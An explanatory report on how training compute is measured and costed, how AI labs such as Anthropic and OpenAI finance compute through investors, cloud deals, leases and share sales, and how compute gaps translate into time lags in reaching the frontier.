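# Training compute, funding and who reaches frontier AI first

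## What training compute is and why it might decide a race

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. For the leading language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. "Compute" alone is a broader term for the computing power used for AI, measured either in operations performed or in the capacity of the available chips. A few labs work at the frontier, the level of the most capable models, and they buy or rent compute on a scale that hardly anyone else can afford. Many people in and around AI companies have concluded that whoever can pay for the most compute will win the race to the most advanced AI.

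That conclusion requires both that funding decides who has compute and that compute decides who reaches frontier AI first. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true while the other is false.

Developers need a lot of money to buy the compute for frontier AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 10,000 times that of GPT-2 and thought another jump of that size possible by 2030. It would take tens of millions of top-end chips and hundreds of billions of dollars. Belfield thought only the largest technology companies and their partners could raise that much, which would exclude start-ups, academic groups and open-source projects. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has since come some way towards such sums, though it rents most of its hardware from larger companies. It had raised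 $141 billion by the time it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and it still had $131 billion in hand, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The money must still be turned into chips, buildings and electricity before it can be used to train a model. Epoch AI, in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), argues from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth.

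Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, and that efficiency probably cannot make up for having a tenth of the compute. The evidence is limited, as the essay acknowledges, and at least one model does not fit the claim neatly. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), came from the largest training run Epoch AI lists as known, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, but the news site Transformer reported in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that it did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

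### What "first" can mean

In September 2024, OpenAI was the first lab to release a new kind of system with o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. Several labs followed within months, and Epoch AI notes that some of them used several times less training compute.

Topping a capability ranking is a different achievement, and which model leads depends on the ranking. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* puts Fable ahead by 167 to 164.

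Reaching the frontier first can also mean being first past a threshold, usually the point at which AI can do AI research by itself. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing as a plan built around "closing the loop", so that AI improves its own successors, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. Crossing such a threshold might itself help a lab pull further ahead, which a high benchmark score doesn't do on its own. Outsiders might not see it happen, since a lab can keep its strongest model in-house.

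### Operations, chips and gigawatts

Researchers count training compute in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second.

In a training run, a cluster of chips performs these operations for weeks or months. The model receives text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and predicts the next one. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. This stage, called pre-training, once used 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Labs now do much more post-training, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. The length of training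 runs has also grown by about 1.4 times a year. Epoch AI expects that growth to stop at around nine months, beyond which a lab does better to wait and start with newer chips and methods.

Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in a number format common in training. Analysts convert other chips into H100-equivalents to total up mixed fleets. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that pre-training achieves 15–35% of the peak.

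Companies often give their capacity in gigawatts of electrical power instead. OpenAI disclosed 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* interprets these figures as most likely the peak draw of the computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) equates the 2025 figure to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Over the two years, OpenAI's power rose between nine- and tenfold and its computing capacity about seventeenfold, because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI needed nearly 2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2023 and about 1.1 in 2025, so the amount of compute a gigawatt represents changes over time.

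### Where a lab's compute goes

A lab uses compute for experiments, for the final training runs of the models it releases, and for inference, which means running a trained model for customers or for the lab's own work. Experiments and final training runs together make up its R&D compute.

Experiments take up most R&D compute spending. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu attribute only 9.6% of it to final training runs. Final runs took 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies whose stock market listings revealed their spending. The rest went to testing ideas at various scales, generating training data and training models that were never released. These percentages are shares of money. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often, so they probably account for a somewhat smaller share of computing operations.

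The share of compute that goes to inference varies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, of which less than a third went to serving customers.

A lab can match the leader's largest training run and still have far less compute for the experiments that show how to do that run well, which complicates comparisons between labs. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted by Transformer, says labs use experiments to make sure the method is right before betting on a long and costly run. Some observers suspect that Grok 4 disappointed because it lacked the improvements that such experiments produce. But a lab that is behind can skip some experiments if it learns what worked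 elsewhere, which brings its total cost closer to that of the final run.

### From model size to operations, and from operations to error

A standard rule of thumb gives the training compute of a language model from two numbers:

C = 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each token passes through the model once, and each parameter takes part in two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter for each token.

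For a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens of text, C = 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a little above the 2 × 10^25 that Belfield gives for GPT-4. Ten thousand H100s running at 30% of their peak would take about 94 days to train it.

Many recent models use only part of their network for each token, and N then counts only the active parameters. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, has 37 billion active parameters, so Epoch AI's estimate of 4 × 10^24 FLOP corresponds to roughly 18 trillion tokens. The rule is less useful when a lab publishes neither the parameter count nor the token count. Epoch AI could estimate ByteDance's Doubao-pro at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP from its parameters and data, but it had to infer the compute for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from remarks about cost, which gave a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

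What a lab gets for these operations is the subject of scaling laws, measured regularities by which a model's error falls as training compute grows. The usual form is a power law:

L = E + A / C^a

L is the model's error in predicting text, and E is a floor that no amount of compute removes. Researchers find A and the exponent a by training a series of models of increasing size and fitting a curve. If a is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error above the floor by about 11%, and a 10,000-fold increase, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, cuts it by about 37%. A lab has to keep multiplying its compute to make steady progress, which is why its costs grow so fast. The curve also lets the lab forecast from cheap runs roughly what an expensive one will achieve, which gives investors a basis for funding it.

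Error in predicting text is only an indirect measure of capability. Epoch AI regards pre-training compute as a primary driver of capability but an increasingly unreliable guide to it, now that labs also rely on reasoning training, synthetic data and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). The frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. A change in training method caused that difference, though labs then used a great deal of compute to exploit it.

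### What a run costs, and what the data centre costs

The most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's database up to July 2026, finds that their cost has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, after inflation. An earlier Epoch AI study, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models*, projected that a run would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. These figures cover hardware wear and electricity during the run, but not the experiments beforehand or the researchers' pay, which the Epoch AI study put at 29–49% of a model's development cost.

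The newest models may already be close to that billion. *My picture of the present in AI*, a page on the forum LessWrong, gives an informal estimate of about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos. That is what 300 megawatts of chips, equal to 200,000 H100s, would perform in three months at 40% of peak in a faster, less precise number format. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, on the same forum, gives the same figure. Both are outsiders' guesses. At $2 per chip-hour, within the range that Denain and Wu use, 200,000 H100s would cost about $880 million for three months.

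Building the data centre costs far more than the run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At that rate, the 300 megawatts in the forum's example would cost about $13 billion to build, roughly fifteen times the price of the run.

Most of the difference arises because the builder pays for equipment that lasts several years, while the run uses it for three months. The rest of the time, the site is used for experiments, other runs and inference. Epoch AI has also estimated the cost of a one-gigawatt site by spreading its capital cost over its working life and adding electricity and upkeep. The total is about $8.5 million per megawatt a year. At that rate, three months on 300 megawatts cost around $640 million, again in the hundreds of millions. If the chips stay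 useful for only three years, the annual cost of the one-gigawatt site rises from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion.

A lab can avoid construction costs by renting compute, but it must pay for more than one training run to stay at the frontier. Forlini (2026) reports, from the company's share filing, that Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, while Mowshowitz puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

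### How a compute gap becomes a time gap

Two labs with the same chips can get different results. Compute efficiency is how much capability a lab gets from a given amount of compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by that efficiency. If a lab finds a method that reaches the same capability with a third of the operations, its run of 10^26 FLOP is equivalent to a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP with the old method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes better training data as well as better algorithms among the sources of efficiency gains, and suggests that data account for most of them.

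Nobody knows the rate of improvement with much precision. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three estimates, all between about threefold and fourfold a year. Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a narrower measure and estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year.

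The same algorithmic improvement may also be worth more to a lab with more compute. Earlier work estimated that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main innovations of the period, surveyed others, and could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale. Much of the rest appeared only as models grew. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Frontier runs are some ten orders of magnitude larger, so applying this pattern to them is a long extrapolation.

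With effective compute as the measure, a lead in compute converts into a lead in time. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor g each year, and a rival has 1/n of the leader's compute at equal efficiency. The rival is now where the leader was T years ago, when the leader had 1/n of what it has today. Over those T years the leader grew by a factor g^T, so g^T = n, and

T = ln n / ln g

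If physical compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, g is 12. With n = 10, T is then 2.30 / 2.48, or 0.93 years, about 11 months. These growth rates are illustrative. Epoch AI currently puts growth in training compute at fivefold a year, but the total capacity of AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, and training runs might eventually slow to that pace. The table shows how much T varies.

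| Physical growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | g | Lag with half the compute | Lag with a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 12 | 3.3 months | 11 months |
| 5× | 3× | 15 | 3.1 months | 10 months |
| 5× | 10× | 50 | 2.1 months | 7 months |
| 2.5× | 3× | 7.5 | 4.1 months | 14 months |

Faster progress shortens the lag in months, although the rival still has a tenth of the compute. A slowdown stretches it.

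scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calls this result the backward-looking gap, meaning how long ago the frontier was where the laggard is now. How long the laggard will take to reach today's frontier depends on its own growth rate. At sixfold a year, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about 15 months. The calculation also assumes equal efficiency. If that rival were three times as efficient as the leader, it would trail by less than six months at g = 12. n also changes over time, since companies increase their compute at different rates. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year and OpenAI's at threefold.

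Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. At g = 12, a seven-month lag corresponds to a rival with a little under a quarter of the leader's compute. MiniMax and Z.ai together spent less than a tenth of what Anthropic did in 2025, so Chinese labs may be getting more from their chips than the formula predicts, perhaps by copying. The best-equipped Chinese labs may also have more compute than those two. Epoch AI has too little data on total budgets to tell whether either explanation is right.

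In a race to automated AI research, it is doubtful that the leader and its rival would keep growing at the same rate. A lab whose AI speeds up its own research would raise its g before other labs raised theirs, and n would grow even if no lab bought more chips.

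## How labs pay for compute, and what each way of paying allows

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the largest of the data-centre owners known as hyperscalers, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The estimate counts rented chips towards their owner's total. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, so most of it counts towards their suppliers' totals. The only major independent lab that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* names as having owned most of its compute is xAI, which SpaceX has since bought.

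Labs can get money for compute from a parent company, a cloud supplier, investors, lenders and lessors, customers or a government. Most combine several of these sources. The mix affects how far ahead a lab can order machines and who decides what runs on them. It also determines who bears the loss if revenue falls short.

### A parent company's cash flow

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI divisions get most of their compute from their parent companies, which pay for it with money from their other businesses, mainly advertising. The parent sets a budget and can order hardware long before any AI product earns enough to pay for it. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon order Nvidia chips years ahead, according to Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works*.

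The parent company also decides how its chips are used. Google divides its chips among DeepMind, other internal uses and outside cloud customers, including Anthropic. Google and Meta run large AI systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI could not tell whether such products, hyperscalers' own labs or cloud customers use the most compute. Google's total number of chips is therefore a poor guide to how many DeepMind can train on.

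If AI revenue disappoints, a parent company is better protected when it has other uses for the same machines. Google could rent out chips that DeepMind no longer needed, or use them for search and advertising. Meta has no cloud division, according to Epoch AI, so it has fewer uses for spare capacity. In both cases the parent takes the loss, and the lab has to accept whatever budget the parent sets next.

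Even these parent companies now use outside investors' money and other companies' hardware. Axios reports that Meta owns most of its data centres but is leasing more to fund its expansion. Meta also rents capacity from Google and from CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips. Outside investors will share ownership of Hyperion, one of Meta's largest planned sites.

### A cloud supplier that is also an investor

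OpenAI began as a non-profit but later created a profit-making arm that could accept investment. A few months after that, in July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider, so part of the investment returned to Microsoft as payment for computing. Microsoft made a larger investment in 2023, which press reports put at $10 billion. OpenAI got access to supercomputers that it could not have paid for alone, and Microsoft got the right to use OpenAI's models in its own products.

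The two companies later loosened the arrangement. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up exclusivity in exchange for first refusal on new capacity, and in October 2025 it gave up first refusal as well. OpenAI then committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI. OpenAI now also rents compute from Oracle and CoreWeave.

Anthropic has made deals of this kind with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Google and Amazon began financing it under agreements from 2023 and 2024. Microsoft pledged up to $5 billion in November 2025, alongside up to $10 billion from Nvidia, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The table compares the three suppliers' latest investments with what Anthropic must spend with them. The spending figures come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and the Google and Amazon investment figures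 come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

| Supplier | Minimum Anthropic must spend | Period | Latest investment in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $10 billion, and up to $20 billion more |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $5 billion, and up to $15 billion more |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Up to $5 billion |

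Google's investment would equal a quarter of the minimum Anthropic must spend with Google. Amazon's would equal less than a fifth of the minimum Anthropic must spend with it, and Microsoft's about a ninth. Spread evenly over the contracts, the three minimums come to about $34 billion a year, and Anthropic has to get most of that money from other sources.

Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. It can end the contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and does not fix the breach, except that it can also cancel any part of the Microsoft deal for which Microsoft has not delivered the machines.

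Google and Amazon attached conditions to their further funding for Anthropic. Amazon will release its $15 billion in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Google's $20 billion, which Anthropic can request until December 2030, depends partly on revenue targets. Anthropic says it has always exceeded such targets, but Google could defer the money if Anthropic missed them. A fall in revenue could therefore delay part of Anthropic's financing just when its fixed payments became hardest to meet.

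Anthropic's suppliers own and run the machines it uses, and they also compete with it. In its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini reports. These companies could also learn from Anthropic's orders how its business is developing. Anthropic has spent years building software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it depends less on any one of them.

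The suppliers have much less power as shareholders. Amazon's stake in Anthropic cannot exceed 12% and Google's cannot exceed 14.99%, unless the investor waives its own limit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic partners are the main holders of a class of non-voting shares, while a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters.

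### Venture and growth capital

Venture capital funds use money from pension funds, endowments and similar investors to buy shares in young companies. Growth funds do the same at a later stage, with larger sums. The lab never has to repay the money and can spend it with any supplier. OpenAI and Anthropic together received over 60% of the venture money committed to US start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the data company PitchBook in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*.

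How much a lab can raise in this way depends on what investors think it is worth. Anthropic raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion in March 2025, $13 billion at $183 billion that September, and $65 billion at $965 billion in May 2026. The investors in each round got roughly 6–7% of the company, but those in the last round paid almost 19 times as much as those in the first.

Labs can also sell shares on the stock market. Anthropic (2026) announced that it received $91.6 billion before fees when it did so in November 2026. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, put the company's valuation at $1.5 trillion, so Anthropic raised almost $118 billion for just under 8% of itself. The sale broke SpaceX's record of $75 billion, set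 in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

These sales brought in far more than Anthropic has needed so far. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic received $110.8 billion from them in the first half of 2026 alone and had spent very little of its funding by the end of June.

If a lab's revenue falls short of expectations, shareholders cannot demand their money back and the lab does not default, but it will find it harder to raise the next round. At a third of the valuation, the shares Anthropic sold in November would have raised about $39 billion. Share prices can also fall quickly. At one point after its June sale, SpaceX traded 15% below its offering price and 49% below its peak.

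Axios suggests that cheap models with openly available weights could weaken the case for investing so heavily in two labs, and that the investors behind venture funds may lose patience. Axios also mentions a similar warning in early 2025, when DeepSeek released a cheap, capable model. But OpenAI and Anthropic have greatly increased their revenue since then.

### Debt, leases and supplier finance

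Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June it had also signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Other companies will buy the chips, put up the buildings and record the cost in their own accounts. Anthropic's promise to pay rent allows them to raise the money.

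Anthropic wants to rely less on the cloud companies by leasing computing equipment. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, its partners will secure the land, power and buildings and run the sites, while Anthropic leases the equipment. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. Anthropic expects the plan to make up a growing share of its compute spending and to bring "long-term economic advantages".

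Suppliers can also lend a lab the money to pay them. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips (TPUs), has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes (written promises to pay later) from Anthropic in place of rent for computing equipment. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that Anthropic can never draw this money as cash. Interest runs at 9% a year, and Broadcom adds it to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of rent paid this way would become a debt of about $1.3 billion after three years. The rate rises to 13% for notes that Anthropic issues during what the contract calls a breach period.

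Amazon holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. The loans were supposed to convert into shares, but that would have taken Amazon above its 12% limit. When they fall due, Amazon can recover the money by deducting it from what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements.

Debt and leases let a lab use machines it could not afford to buy, but the lab must keep making payments even if its customers leave. Some of Anthropic's power agreements last 20 years, while its chip leases last five, so it may have to keep filling a site with new equipment or pay for electricity it does not need. Lessors also take a risk, because if a large tenant failed to pay, they would have to find another customer for the chips, perhaps while other labs were also cutting back.

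### The lab's own revenue

In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue. Parekh reports that this had fallen to 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026, when the company made an operating profit of $974 million. Quarterly revenue had grown from $376 million to $11.6 billion. Anthropic had arranged much of its capacity in advance, so its costs did not rise with each new customer.

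The improvement partly reversed in the third quarter. Revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter to $17 billion, but compute costs rose 77% to $9.9 billion, or 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic had bought $5 billion of compute at short notice, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company blamed its operating loss mainly on this purchase and on $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. A lab that waits for revenue before ordering compute may have to pay such prices, or may not find the capacity.

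Anthropic's net losses were much larger, at $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 and $23.3 billion in the third quarter, but they are a poor measure of its ability to pay for compute. Most of the loss in each period came from notes that investors could convert into shares. The value of the notes rose with the company's valuation, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss, although it paid out no cash. Its operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half.

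A lab can spend its revenue without giving any investor or supplier a say. But most of Anthropic's customers can leave more easily than Anthropic can leave its suppliers. Customers who pay by usage provided 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many contracts let them cut back or stop with little or no notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company has begun offering discounts to business customers who sign multi-year contracts they cannot cancel.

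### Public money

The European Union plans to build several "AI gigafactories", large computing centres for developing advanced models. Public bodies and groups of companies would share the cost. In 2025, the European Commission initially proposed a €20 billion fund for four or five sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

Public funders can reserve some computing time for researchers and smaller companies, which would otherwise struggle to get it. Public funding does not depend on any lab's revenue, although the private partners will still need paying customers.

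The first outline would not have enabled a European lab to match the leaders. Its five sites would have held about 500,000 chips in total, shared among many users. OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Each newer chip is equivalent to more than one H100, but the leaders are buying those too. The proposed fund was also much smaller than the sum Anthropic raised in November 2026.

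### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic left the total for its compute commitments blank in its October prospectus, so reporters added up the contracts it described. They did not all include the same ones, and their totals ranged from $475 billion to about $800 billion. A week later Anthropic published a figure of $895.4 billion. The table shows what each total covers.

| Total | What it covers |
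|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Purchases of cloud capacity |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of deals that start in 2026 and 2027, and $125–150 billion of TPU capacity for delivery in 2028–2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | Purchases of cloud capacity and chip leases |
| About $800 billion | Contracts listed by supplier, including about $161 billion of TPU leases through Broadcom |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total for purchases and leases, including leases that have not started and deals signed after September |

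Kahn gives both the $475 billion and the $750 billion figures. The $275 billion difference about equals the $125.2 billion of rent under Anthropic Direct plus $150 billion, the top estimate for the later TPU capacity. Forlini's range of $542–567 billion includes the TPU capacity but doesn't list that rent separately.

Interest probably explains most of the remaining gap between Kahn's total and the $800 billion that Mowshowitz and Parekh give. Parekh counts $161 billion of five-year leases. Rent of $125.2 billion would come to about the same amount with interest at 10% a year, so the two figures may well describe the same leases. Using the $161 billion figure brings Kahn's total to about $786 billion.

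Anthropic's own total is even larger, though it excludes capacity for which the company has not committed to a fixed sum. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) puts the expected cost of that capacity at another $150–175 billion, which would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

Anthropic may never have to pay all of this. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion comes from agreements that include a right to cancel or start only if certain conditions are met. The prospectus lists one such agreement with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion. Without these agreements, the total is about $682 billion.

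The timing of the payments matters more than the total. Anthropic's compute commitments had reached $900.9 billion by 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

Anthropic held $131.9 billion at the end of September, and the November share sales brought its funds to roughly $250 billion before fees. That is more than three times what it owes in the first year, but only about 55% of what it owes by the end of 2030.

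From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the payments average about $117 billion a year. If compute continued to cost about 50 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need around $234 billion a year in revenue to cover them, about three and a half times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Its revenue grew twelvefold in the year to that quarter, so it could get there with much slower growth. But if revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, the commitments due in the next 12 months alone would slightly exceed a year's revenue, leaving nothing for salaries.

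Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows what revenue that capacity will bring. If it orders too little, it loses customers to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. Amodei said the company plans around a low forecast, near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times out of ten.

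### Ordering years ahead, and depending on a competitor

Google and Meta can order compute years ahead of AI revenue because their other businesses pay for it. Anthropic has been able to do the same by raising far more from investors than it has spent. The cash also makes its long contracts more credible to suppliers, which must spend heavily before they receive any rent. Leases and supplier loans let Anthropic get more compute with the same cash, but they increase its fixed payments. The conditional investments from Google and Amazon are less useful for planning because much of the money arrives only after Anthropic reaches a target.

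Depending on a competitor is mainly a problem for labs that rent from the large cloud companies. Google, for example, could favour its own frontier lab, DeepMind, when chips are scarce. But it also has good reasons to supply Anthropic, because it owns part of the company and gets paid for capacity only after delivering it. Contract terms would matter most in a severe shortage, because each chip Google delivered to Anthropic would be one that DeepMind could not use.

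Anthropic Direct would reduce this dependence, but probably not end it. The company would deal with landlords and equipment suppliers that don't compete with it in AI. Yet the leases Parekh describes are for Google's TPUs, and Anthropic plans to buy more TPU capacity until 2031. A lab with plenty of cash can choose among more suppliers, but it still has to buy from the few companies that make or own advanced chips, and some are its rivals.

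## The case that the best-funded computing effort wins

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit lab funded by donations. Its founders first planned to raise $100 million. Elon Musk, one of the founders, thought that figure would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and urged the others to announce $1 billion. The non-profit raised far less, with under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from other donors, according to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024).

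Within four years the founders had concluded that donations could not pay for the compute they needed. Their emails from that period, many made public during a lawsuit, show how they reached that conclusion and contain most of the arguments people in the industry still use.

### From donations to a capped-profit company

In February 2016, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that AI lacked key ideas, that top people produce such ideas, and that massive clusters of chips "play a less important role".

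By June 2017, Sutskever had changed his mind. A large cluster had previously only let a lab run more experiments at once, so a university group could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of chips in a single experiment, so they could run one 100 times bigger without taking much longer. He now estimated that a lab needed 10 to 100 times as much hardware as before to be competitive.

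A month later Sutskever sent Musk a fuller argument, which OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. He wrote that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7–10 days to train, because researchers lose track of experiments that run longer. Hardware speed therefore limits what they can discover, much as clever physicists can't make up for a particle accelerator that is too small. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had around 100,000 GPUs, the chips most labs train on. OpenAI had 600, and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. Beyond that, he wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

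The founders agreed that summer to create a for-profit company, but the talks broke down when Musk demanded majority ownership and the role of chief executive. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Tesla, wrote Musk an email that appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Karpathy suspected that compute would be "necessary (and possibly even sufficient)" to reach AGI. He argued that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s and that any lab could quickly copy a published improvement. Google could apply such an improvement at a scale that OpenAI's "funding model" would never support, so OpenAI's open research might be helping Google. Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, whose car sales could pay for the research. Musk agreed, but the others did not want to join Tesla, and he left the board in February. In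 December he told them that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company controlled by its non-profit. Returns were capped at 100 times the investment for first-round investors, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. OpenAI explained that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, "in addition to algorithmic innovations", and that it would need billions of dollars for cloud compute, supercomputers and staff. Microsoft's first $1 billion arrived four months later. Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, called it petty cash compared with what the lab would need.

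OpenAI published many of these emails while Musk was suing it over the change, so it had a motive to make the for-profit company look unavoidable. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, testified that there was no other way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). But Musk also said in a court filing, quoted in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, that the founders had worried in 2017 that donations would fall short. The jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, but the company's lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), so the verdict is little evidence of whether another way of raising money would have worked.

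OpenAI has also dropped its capped-profit structure. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, which must consider its mission as well as its profits, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Altman had written that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", as quoted in *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*. He evidently no longer expected a single winner, although OpenAI was spending more on compute than ever.

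### The argument in four premises

Several writers have since developed parts of the founders' argument. Together, they come to this:

1. Capability rises with compute.
2. Gains in efficiency help rich and poor labs alike, so the gap between them stays the same.
3. The price of a frontier training system rises faster than newcomers can raise money.
4. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more compute.

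The premises about capability and efficiency link compute to being first. Those about prices and revenue link funding to compute.

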